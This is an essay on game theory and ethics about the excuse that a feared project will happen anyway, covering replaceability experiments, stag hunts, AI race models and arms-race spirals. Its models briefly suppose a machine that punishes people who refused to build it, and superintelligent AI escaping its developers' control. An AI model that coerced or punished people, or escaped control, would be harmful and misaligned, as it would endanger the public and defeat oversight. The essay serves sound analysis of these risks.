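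He is probably right about George. But his assumption that other people have made up their minds does not hold when they are helping because they expect everyone else to help. Glover called such processes spirals, and gave the example of a small political party whose growing vote persuades more people that it could win. A well-known sceptic who joins a feared project may persuade others that resistance is over, and her estimate of p₁ should include the people who then join. An unknown engineer who joins quietly has much less of this influence. Glover admitted that side effects will not always be enough to condemn the weapons scientist, particularly one with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work.

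Another reply to the excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejected this reply, using an argument from the philosopher David Lyons. A fair description of George's act would be "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". If everyone in that position did the same, the result would be no worse than if they all refused and others took the jobs. If we leave the replacements out of the description, the test gives a different answer, but following it may then have terrible results. For example, a country might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, even though its armed neighbours would then destroy it.

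Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet together they killed him. Parfit restricted the set to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that adding a bystander to the group doesn't make her guilty. On this view, reluctant engineers who build a machine together may all be acting wrongly, even if each is right that the others would have finished it without her. Parfit's claim is about blame and doesn't change anyone's p₁. Whether one engineer's refusal is a sign that others like her are refusing is a separate question about correlated choices.

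People may give some weight to replaceability when they judge how responsible someone is. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, developed a psychological model that estimates how likely the outcome would have been to change if someone else had taken the person's place. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder it would have been to find a replacement. It doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

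Glover worried about what would happen if many people accepted that harmful acts are permissible when they make no difference. According to the Pomona notes, he expected people to excuse terrible behaviour with bad arguments that their own actions made no difference, and he considered whether the principle might have to be kept secret by a few people.

### Experiments on the excuse

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped the energy company Enron hide its losses, later said that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote him and test how much the thought of being replaceable influences people when real money and lives depend on their choices.

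In an experiment in Bonn, 252 people, mostly students, chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Before choosing, they watched a video of mice dying in gas. The mice they could save were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them all, but the participants learned this only afterwards. Of the participants, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died, and each member who took it received €10 whatever the others did. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups.

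Every mouse in the groups died, mostly because one person taking the money was enough to kill all eight. If people in groups had taken the money as often as those who decided alone, all eight members would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. The rise of about 13 percentage points in the share of people who took the money is a better measure of the excuse's effect. It may understate that effect, because a decisive person in a group would kill eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 percent of people deciding alone would kill eight mice for €10.

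Each group member also estimated the chance that the seven others had all refused, which was the chance that her own choice would decide the outcome. People who thought this chance was low were much more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues assume that someone who cares about consequences takes the money if it is worth at least the moral cost of the deaths multiplied by the chance of being decisive. This rule has the same form as the condition for helping, with the €10 in place of p₀ × g − c, the chance of being decisive in place of p₁ − p₀, and the moral cost in place of H. If a participant puts her chance of being decisive at 10 percent, she takes the money unless avoiding the deaths is worth more than €100 to her. Not everyone reasoned this way, since 17.9 percent of the participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money.

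People who had taken the money might have said that the others would take it too, to excuse themselves. A second experiment helps rule this out. Participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, either alone or in groups of eight. In a group, a joint donation of €120 went ahead only if nobody took the money. Of those choosing alone, 39.7 percent took the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups. When 87 observers with no stake in the choice estimated the chance that a group member would be decisive, their average estimate was close to that of the group members.

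Both the observers and the group members greatly overestimated this chance, which was about 0.2 percent. The excuse was therefore more accurate than they realised, and experience made the group members use it more. When they chose again after learning that their group had lost its donation, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. Among people deciding alone, the share hardly changed. In another version, 240 people decided one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95 percent of those who came later took it too.

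These designs suit the excuse unusually well because one selfish person is enough to cause all the harm. In a project that needs many helpers, each would have a different chance of being decisive. The experiments also didn't threaten anyone who refused, so their results apply to people who help for a reward rather than those who help out of fear.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, studied the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, using laboratory markets where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade a single unit, and in another up to three, so a person who held back could still reduce the total. In a third, any trader could supply the whole market, so holding back achieved nothing. In that market, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively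 large harm, compared with 16 and 32 percent in the other two. A few ruthless traders could not account for the difference, since the result was the same when the researchers grouped together people with similar, middling moral preferences. Participants also traded more when the researchers led them to believe that more of the others were trading. They judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the excuse changed what they did much more than what they thought was right.

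*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people did not use the excuse where there was a social norm that the selfish act was immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, an earlier talk by Bartling (2015), suggested that a clear norm makes people attend to their own conduct instead of the final outcome. The published version of the 2017 paper (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues' traders recognised a norm and broke it anyway, so a norm does not always stop people from using the excuse.

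Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested the excuse outside the laboratory in a survey of 2,369 people in Germany. Respondents chose, for example, between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. Some first read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. In the preliminary results, this raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. The same excuse raised the share choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence is weaker, and had no clear effect on the choice between imported and local apples. Telling people that the seat might otherwise stay empty raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points.

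No respondent travelled. The researchers picked a fifth of them at random and carried out one of each person's choices, either paying the person the money saved by the cheaper option or donating to a climate charity to match the emissions avoided by the greener one. Nobody else could take a respondent's place in that decision. Some people still seem to have acted on the excuse, which described the imaginary flight accurately enough but was false of the donation.

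## Work out which game the possible helpers are playing

The condition for helping, p₀ × g > c + (p₁ − p₀) × H, treats p₀ as fixed. But p₀ is the chance that the feared agent arises without a particular person's help, so it depends on how many others help. If they are weighing the same argument, each person's p₀ depends on what the rest decide, so each has to work out which game they are all playing.

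### A hundred possible helpers

Suppose that each of the hundred reluctant engineers, by helping, adds 0.006 to the chance that the machine will exist. The chance is then zero if nobody helps and 0.6 if everybody does. As before, c = 5, g = 50 and H = 1,000.

If n of the other engineers help, then:

- an engineer who refuses has an expected loss of 0.006n × 1,050, which is 6.3n
- an engineer who helps has an expected loss of 5 + 0.006(n + 1) × 1,000, which is 11 + 6n.

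Helping is the better choice for one person when 0.3n is more than 11, where n is the number of others who help. The *tipping point* is the value of n above which this is true. Here it lies between 36 and 37, so helping is better once at least 37 others help.

| Other engineers who help | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she helps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | Refuse |
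| 20 | 126 | 131 | Refuse |
| 36 | 226.8 | 227 | Refuse |
| 37 | 233.1 | 233 | Help |
| 60 | 378 | 371 | Help |
| 99 | 623.7 | 605 | Help |

The engineers are playing a stag hunt with a hundred players. Unless they choose at random, the game has exactly two equilibria. In one, nobody helps and each engineer's payoff is 0. Anyone who helped alone would lose 11. In the other, everybody helps and each engineer's payoff is about −605. Anyone who refused alone would lose 623.7. No number of helpers in between is stable, because if helping is worthwhile for those who have joined, it is also worthwhile for those who haven't.

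In the example, if all hundred engineers expect one another to help, the expectation is self-fulfilling, as it was for Merton's depositors. Each engineer ends up 605 worse off than if they had all expected one another not to help, even though the machine, the punishment and the engineers' wishes are the same in both cases.

An engineer who joins the other 99 saves herself 18.7 but adds 6 to the expected loss of each of them, or 594 in all. Each of the others also adds 6 to her expected loss by joining.

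### When fear is not the only motive

Fear of punishment cannot start this project, because if nobody else helps, p₀ is zero and there will be no machine to punish anyone who refuses. Engineers motivated only by this fear are therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma in this example.

Pay can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the project pays each helper a bonus worth 12, whether or not the machine ever works. An engineer who helps alone gains 12, gives up 5 and adds 6 to her own expected loss, so she ends up 1 better off. Helping is now better for each engineer whatever the others do, but if all hundred help, each loses 593 on average instead of nothing. Assurances that the others will refuse no longer give anyone a selfish reason to refuse.

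A group of enthusiasts has the same effect. If 37 of the hundred want the machine and will work on it regardless, each of the remaining 63 does better by helping, whatever the other reluctant engineers do. Yet each would lose 233.1 on average if all 63 refused, and loses 605 if all 63 help. With only 20 enthusiasts, the reluctant engineers are still in a stag hunt, but once 17 of them help, the others do better by helping too. So when Benton's colleagues worry about who would replace them, it matters how many enthusiasts there are and how much they could do without reluctant colleagues.

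### Two developers and a shared risk

Most models of AI development have two players. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) considered two developers who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. He had attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where people disagreed about whether this decision was a prisoner's dilemma, and he built a model to find out when it would be.

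A developer who starts a process gets a benefit of 1, and the rival gets none. Each process causes expected damage of r, which both developers suffer equally. The table shows one developer's payoff under two assumptions about the damage.

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks add up: start** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **Risks add up: hold back** | −r | 0 |
| **Risks do not add up: start** | 1 − r | 1 − r |
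| **Risks do not add up: hold back** | −r | 0 |

If the risks add up, starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 and a harm of r whatever his rival does, so starting is dominant when r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, so both would prefer that neither started when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/4, for example, both start and each loses 1/2. At r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. At r = 3/2, holding back is dominant because starting harms a developer more than it benefits him.

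A second process might add no risk, if recursive self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does and nobody knows which. In that case, if the rival starts, starting is better than holding back by exactly 1, however large r is. If the rival holds back, starting is better only when r is below 1. So when r is below 1, both developers start and both gain, and there is no dilemma. When r is above 1, each wants to do whatever the other does and both prefer that neither starts, so the game is a stag hunt.

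Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these extremes. The same calculation works for a case in between, where a second process adds half as much damage as the first and each developer gets 1 − 1.5r if both start.

| Expected damage r | Risks add up | Second process adds half | Risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
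| 1/2 to 2/3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
| 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both gain by starting |
| 1 to 2 | Holding back is dominant | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Above 2 | Holding back is dominant | Holding back is dominant | Stag hunt |

Two people may therefore disagree only about the size of one number when one calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma and the other calls it a stag hunt. None of these columns is a prisoner's dilemma for someone who thinks the expected damage to himself is greater than his private benefit.

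The hundred engineers are in a stag hunt for a different reason. Each engineer's help adds its own risk, so the risks add up. But the more people help, the more likely the machine is to exist and punish refusers, so helping becomes the better choice for each engineer once enough others do it.

### Candles in a flammable house

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt in his second case with a story that he thinks fits better than the one about hunters. Two tenants rent separate apartments in the same house. The builders cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, but if the materials are flammable and either tenant lights one, the whole house will burn down with everything they own. He assumes that the tenants themselves would escape, because otherwise they would think about moving out, and humanity cannot move off the planet. Neither tenant would light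 a candle if she lived there alone. But if her neighbour is already lighting candles, her own won't affect whether the house burns, so she may as well enjoy some too.

Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this equilibrium when not lighting candles is so obviously the default. The best explanation he can think of is habit. Perhaps the tenants have always lit tiny candles, which gave off too little heat to start a fire. One day the shops have only very large ones. The risk has changed completely, but each tenant still expects the other to light candles because they always have. AI developers may similarly expect one another to go ahead with recursive self-improvement because they have all gone ahead with everything before it.

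Habit is only a possible explanation, and Conitzer gives no evidence that developers' expectations formed this way. But habit can bring a group to the bad equilibrium without anyone deciding to go there. Suppose the hundred engineers have worked together for years on a harmless machine, and a new design turns it into the dangerous one. They all expect to see each other at work the next morning, so the number of helpers starts at a hundred, far above the tipping point, before anyone has made a choice about the new machine.

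In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work humans can. A catastrophe would ruin both players, whichever of them caused it. The loss therefore counts against both deploying and waiting, and it cancels out when a player compares the two. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe does not deter either player.

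This follows if the rival is going to deploy anyway, and Tan acknowledges that the model starts from a race already under way. That is the position of a tenant whose neighbour has lit the candles. The result also requires that a player's own deployment add nothing to the risk. The engineers' help does add to the risk, so a larger shared harm deters them. Doubling H from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of other helpers needed to make helping worthwhile from 37 to 57. If H is above about 4,100, an engineer does better by not helping even when all 99 others help, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

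### A race with a winner

People who talk about an AI race usually fear that a rival will succeed, whereas Conitzer's developers don't mind. Vaughn Papenhausen, a philosophy lecturer, included this fear in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post. In the post's model, two sides decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. The winner gets W and the loser gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. With probability q, the winning side loses control of its AI and both sides get D, a large negative number. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything.

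The table gives one side's expected payoff, first as a formula and then for W = 10 and D = −90.

| | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − q)W + qD | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | qD | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −(1 − q)W + qD | −14 | −26 |

If the rival builds, building is always better, by (1 − q)W. If the rival holds back, building pays only when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. Rearranging gives the threshold:

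**q = W / (W + |D|)**

When the chance of doom is below the threshold, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side would rather hold back if the other does, so the race is a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Papenhausen was replying to Hunter Ash's argument that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

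The threshold comes from comparing building alone with nobody building. The rival doesn't win in either case, so the threshold doesn't depend on how terrible losing would be or which side is more likely to win. But the worse losing would be, the more dangerous it is for a side to hold back when it doubts the other's restraint.

There can be a prisoner's dilemma here even though the risks don't add up, since only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. Conitzer's second case has no such dilemma. The difference is that here a rival's success harms the other side. Suppose that in Conitzer's case one developer's success lowers the other's payoff by 1/2, in addition to the shared damage, and that r = 3/4. Each developer then gets −1/4 if both start and 0 if neither does, but each does better by starting, whatever the other does. So Conitzer's result that there is no dilemma when risks don't add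 up holds only if a rival's success is harmless or beneficial.

A commenter on Papenhausen's post doubted that disaster must be much worse than winning is good. Someone who wants to use the resources of the universe for his own values might gain more from winning than he would lose from extinction, though few officials reason this way. It is easier to imagine an ageing executive hoping that superintelligence would save him from dying of old age, and that hope could raise his threshold a good deal.

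Others had already challenged the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, started with a prisoner's dilemma and adjusted the payoffs. They lowered the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Mutual restraint also pays 3, so they concluded that racing is no longer dominant. But if its rival races, a side gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore sometimes better and never worse, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. Restraint can be the better choice only if mutual restraint pays more than racing alone, as it does above Papenhausen's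 threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their numbers are crude and that the risks may be worse than their payoffs reflect.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) still begins with the older model, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which each side's best policy is to sabotage the other.

### What the two-player models leave out

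Papenhausen's two sides agree on q. Suppose instead that W is 10 and D is −90 for both, but one side puts q at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. The optimist builds whatever the other side does. The pessimist would hold back if her rival did, but she knows the optimist will build. Building then gives her −18 and holding back gives her −26, so she builds too. A single optimist is therefore enough to remove the good equilibrium. By contrast, in the version of Conitzer's model where risks add up, a pessimist who puts r above 1 holds back even against an optimist.

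The two sides are also equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state start ahead. Each state either races, accepting a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for safety, which makes it less likely to win but still able to. If the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give equal states a stag hunt when catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Now suppose that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and that one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both race. Then the leader does better to pause and the laggard does better to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. It is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and assuring the laggard that the leader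 will pause doesn't help, because the laggard would race anyway.

A rival's success may also bring benefits. In the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the country that comes second still gains from adopting the winner's technology. Countries therefore accelerate for the advantage of coming first over coming second, rather than for the whole value of AGI. The model contains a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions, and cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of acceleration exceed the advantage of coming first.

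If a rival's success is beneficial enough, both sides may prefer racing to restraint, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example. In each round of its game, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival gets 2.4, and the rival gets 0.6. Unsafe development therefore gives a player more in every round, whatever the rival does, but the game isn't a dilemma until the players take account of disaster. Mutual safety gives the higher total payoff only if the risk of disaster that builds up over the race can exceed about 13 percent.

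Real developers can also watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do so continually while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is high, there is an equilibrium in which the firms try to keep pace with safety research, but none in which both always race. At intermediate levels of risk, both equilibria exist.

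In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of the middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival always races, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about anyone else's losses.

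All these models treat a company or a country as one player with one set of payoffs. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A chief executive's W can therefore be far larger than the public's, while D is about the same for both. The executive could be in a prisoner's dilemma with other chief executives over a decision that would be a stag hunt if their customers made it.

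The fact that AI companies are racing does not show which game they are playing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that they are moving fast and say they are racing, but argues that speed is not clearly good for them, even selfishly. Players stuck in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt behave just like players in a prisoner's dilemma. To tell the two games apart, one has to find out what each company would do if the others stopped.

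### An agent that spares nobody

The engineers help because the machine would treat refusers worse than helpers. If it would kill its builders along with everybody else, g is zero, and an engineer's expected loss is 6n if she refuses and 11 + 6n if she helps. Refusing is better by 11 however many others help, so in the only equilibrium nobody helps.

A small treatment gap isn't enough to change this. Even with all 99 others helping, an engineer gains by joining them only if the gap, g, is above about 18.5. How likely the machine is to keep to its design also matters. If there is only an even chance that it will treat helpers better by 50, and it otherwise treats everyone alike, the gap averages 25, and an engineer gains by helping only if at least 74 others help. If the chance is one in three, an engineer never gains by helping.

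A dictator who rewards his early supporters can give people a stronger selfish reason to help than a machine that would kill them all, even though the machine is far more frightening. Someone can treat her fear of refusing as a reason to help build the feared agent only if she believes it will be powerful enough to punish people and controllable enough to spare those who helped. The more she doubts that anyone can control it, the less she can expect to gain by helping.

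The tenants in the flammable house show the limit of this point. A fire would harm them both, but each still has a reason to light candles if the other does, because she enjoys them before the house burns. Similarly, a salary is worth having even from a company whose product may kill its staff. In Papenhausen's model, the remaining reason to build is the chance that the winner will keep control. If a rival builds, building is better than not building by (1 − q)W, where q is the chance of disaster. With W = 10, that advantage is 8 if q is 20 percent, 1 if q is 90 percent, and zero if disaster is certain.

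A commenter on Papenhausen's post asked about this case, in which everyone is ruined no matter who builds. Papenhausen replied that both sides then prefer to hold back, but in the model only when q is exactly 1. They would hold back over a wider range of q if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, because building would then add risk even after the rival had built. The same effect appears in Conitzer's first case, where a developer who expects more damage than benefit holds back whatever his rival does.

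## Work out how much distrust makes helping the better choice

In a stag hunt, a possible helper wants to do what enough of the others do, but she has to choose before she knows what they will do. Her choice depends on her *distrust* of them, x, the probability she gives to another person's helping or building. Someone who says that the feared agent is coming anyway is usually claiming that x is high. The payoffs determine how high x must be before helping becomes the better choice.

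### The threshold for two developers

In Conitzer's model of two developers, suppose again that a second process of recursive self-improvement adds no further risk. Starting then gives a developer 1 − r, and holding back gives him −rx on average, since he suffers the damage only if his rival starts. Starting is better when 1 − r is greater than −rx, or:

**x > 1 − 1/r**

If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the same calculation gives x > 2(1 − 1/r), so a developer needs twice as much distrust to justify starting.

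| Expected damage r | Distrust needed if a second process adds no risk | Distrust needed if it adds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | Starting is never better |
| 10 | 90% | Starting is never better |

According to premise 1 of the inevitability argument, the feared agent will probably exist. At r = 10, that is not enough to make starting the better choice. A developer who is 80 percent sure that his rival will start gets −9 by starting and −8 on average by holding back. Conitzer used r = 3/2 as an illustration, but thought that most people at the FAR.AI event would have put r much higher. On their view, a developer has a selfish reason to start only if he is very sure that his rival will.

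Papenhausen's race, in which each side also fears the other's success, has a similar threshold. If winning is worth 10, disaster is worth −90 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, a side does better by building when x is above 56 percent. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the threshold rises to 89 percent.

### The threshold for a hundred engineers

Each of the hundred engineers does better by helping when 0.3n is greater than 11, where n is the number of the other 99 who help. She doesn't know n, but each extra helper changes the comparison by the same 0.3, so she needs only the expected value of n. She should help if that is more than about 37. If she thinks each of the others has the same chance x of helping, she should help if x is above 37 percent.

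Because only the average matters, she may have reason to help even if she thinks it likely that nobody else will. Suppose she sees a 60 percent chance that none of the others will help and a 40 percent chance that all 99 will. On average, she expects 39.6 of them to help. Her expected loss is 249.5 if she refuses and 248.6 if she helps, so helping is very slightly better.

### When she has no idea what the others will do

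In a stag hunt, game theorists call a choice *risk dominant* if it does better against a player who is equally likely to make either choice. Against such a player in the hunters' game, hunting the stag is worth 2 on average and hunting the hare is worth 3, so hunting the hare is risk dominant. If a second process adds no risk, starting is risk dominant for Conitzer's developers when r is between 1 and 2. At r = 3/2, two developers who each think the other is equally likely to start or hold back will both start and each lose 1/2, when they could have lost nothing. At r = 3, the same uncertainty would lead both to hold back.

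With a hundred players, the usual test is to suppose that every number of other helpers, from 0 to 99, is equally likely. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides describe risk dominance as roughly the best response to such a belief. The average number of other helpers is then 49.5, so an engineer who helps avoids a punishment of 0.3 × 49.5 = 14.85 on average. That is more than the 11 she gives up, so she helps. If the engineers have no idea how many of their colleagues will help, and all reason this way, they all help, although each would have preferred that nobody did.

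The result depends on the size of the harm and of the threat. If the shared harm were more than about 1,640, or the treatment gap less than about 37, an engineer with no idea what the others will do would do better to refuse.

She could also represent her ignorance by imagining that each colleague tosses a coin. The average is still 49.5 helpers, so the result here is the same. The choice between the two assumptions would matter if the machine could exist only with help from at least 60 of the other engineers. The chance of getting that many is 40 percent if every number is equally likely, but about 2 percent if each of the 99 tosses a coin. Treating every number as equally likely suits someone who suspects that a common cause, such as a rumour or the mood in the building, will push most of her colleagues the same way.

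Neither belief comes from studying the colleagues. An engineer who has worked with them for years probably knows something about what they want, and she has no reason to assume 50-50 odds instead.

### Reciprocal fear

Expectations about other people also depend on what those people expect. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) retells an episode from Thucydides in which diplomats from the island state of Corcyra wanted Athens to side with them against Corinth, an ally of Sparta. Their decisive argument was that war between Athens and Sparta was coming anyway. Meanwhile, Corinthian diplomats were reproaching the Spartans for not striking before Athens grew stronger. According to Thucydides, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted war, but war broke out after each became convinced that it was imminent.

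The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into such a war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so either man may shoot first in self-defence. Schelling noted that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint assets are in the same position.

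In his first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality, and both sides know these probabilities. If both are 20 percent, choosing peace is worth 0.64 to a side that expects the other to choose it too, and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If both are 80 percent, the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. Surprisingly, fear of the other side adds nothing to the original risk of an attack when the probabilities are below 50 percent, and makes attack certain when they are above it. Thinking about what the other side expects doesn't add to the fear if both sides can see that the original risk is too small to justify an attack.

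Schelling then looked for what could make fear grow gradually. One possibility is nervousness. If the householder becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, and the burglar can see this, each man's fear increases the other's. Another is an imperfect warning system. A country that fears a surprise attack can set its alarms to react to weaker evidence, but this increases the chance that a flock of seagulls will trigger a "retaliation". Its enemy then has more to fear and does the same. A third is a group that decides by vote. If its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate, more of them will vote to attack as the threat grows, which makes an attack more likely.

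### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that differences between people are enough to produce the spiral, even when everyone is calm and calculating. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that doesn't build while the other does loses d. A country that builds loses c, but gains μ if the other doesn't build. Each country knows its own c but not the other's. This loss may include the leader's moral reluctance or the political damage from spending the money on weapons.

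A country whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does. Call it a hawk. Any other country builds only if it distrusts its rival enough. If it thinks the rival will build with probability x, building is better when:

**c < μ + x(d − μ)**

Suppose that costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 and that μ is 5, so 5 percent of countries are hawks. Let d be 110, which means that even the most peaceful country would rather build than face an armed rival without new weapons. The reasoning then runs as follows:

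1. Hawks build, so x is at least 5 percent.
2. Any country with a cost below 5 + 0.05 × 105 = 10.25 therefore builds as well, and x is at least 10.25 percent.
3. Any country with a cost below 5 + 0.1025 × 105 = 15.8 therefore builds, and so on.

The table continues the calculation. Its last column shows what happens if d is only 50, which means half of all countries would not build even if they were certain that the rival would.

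| Step in the reasoning | Share that builds if d = 110 | Share that builds if d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 5 | 28% | 9% |
| 10 | 63% | 9% |
| 15 | 100% | 9% |

When d is 110, the only equilibrium is for every type of country to build, although 95 percent of countries would rather that nobody did. Even if μ is 1, so that only one country in a hundred is a hawk, the chain still reaches every country, though it takes 27 steps instead of 15. When d is 50, the chain soon stops, because so many countries would never build that the others have little to fear.

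The political scientist Robert Jervis had blamed such spirals partly on leaders who did not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders arm even though they understand everything about their situation except each other's costs of arming.

The chain works only if there are people at every level of reluctance, each just willing to follow those before them. Suppose that 5 percent of countries are hawks and all the others have costs between 60 and 100. At the second step, only a country with a cost below 10.25 would join the hawks. None has a cost that low, so the other 95 percent can stay at peace. The chain also fails if everyone knows one side's cost and that cost is high enough.

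Non-binding talk can also break the chain. In Baliga and Sjöström's second result, each country says "hawk" or "dove" before it decides whether to build. The messages are informative, even though every country wants the other not to build, because countries with fairly low costs, just above those of the hawks, say "hawk". These countries care most about matching what the other side does, and saying "hawk" lets them know what will happen next. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds, and if only one does, both build. The countries that say "dove" are then mostly peaceful, with a few very aggressive ones and none in between, and the chain can't cross that gap. If hawks are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The peaceful countries still run a risk, because the aggressive minority also says "dove". Baliga and Sjöström compare that minority to Hitler,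 who signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

### The same chain among the engineers

So far every engineer has given up the same amount, 5, by helping. Suppose instead that the amounts are spread evenly between −8 and 18, so the average is still 5. A negative amount means that the engineer would enjoy the work or wants the machine. An engineer who gives up c does better by helping when 0.3n is greater than c + 6, where 6 is how much her help adds to the shared harm she suffers.

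Eight engineers have a cost below −6, so they help even if nobody else does. Once they help, helping becomes worthwhile for nine more, and the total climbs from 17 to 27, 39, 53, 69, 87 and finally 100. Eight enthusiasts are therefore enough to tip the rest, compared with the 37 helpers it took when every engineer had a cost of 5. Refusal by everyone is no longer an equilibrium. With this many people, the chain would run the same way even if everyone knew everyone else's cost.

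Now suppose that the eight enthusiasts remain but the other 92 all have a cost of about 6. The average cost and the number of enthusiasts are the same as before, but the chain stops at eight because nobody else is willing to join when only eight people have. An engineer who wants to know whether the project will grow should therefore look at the people who are mildly in favour as well as the enthusiasts.

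### Slightly different private information

A different kind of uncertainty can also leave a stag hunt with a single equilibrium. In a *global game*, the players want the same things, unlike Baliga and Sjöström's countries, but have slightly different information about their situation. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the idea and showed that in games with two players and two choices, as the differences in information become very small, reasoning about each other forces the players to make the risk-dominant choice.

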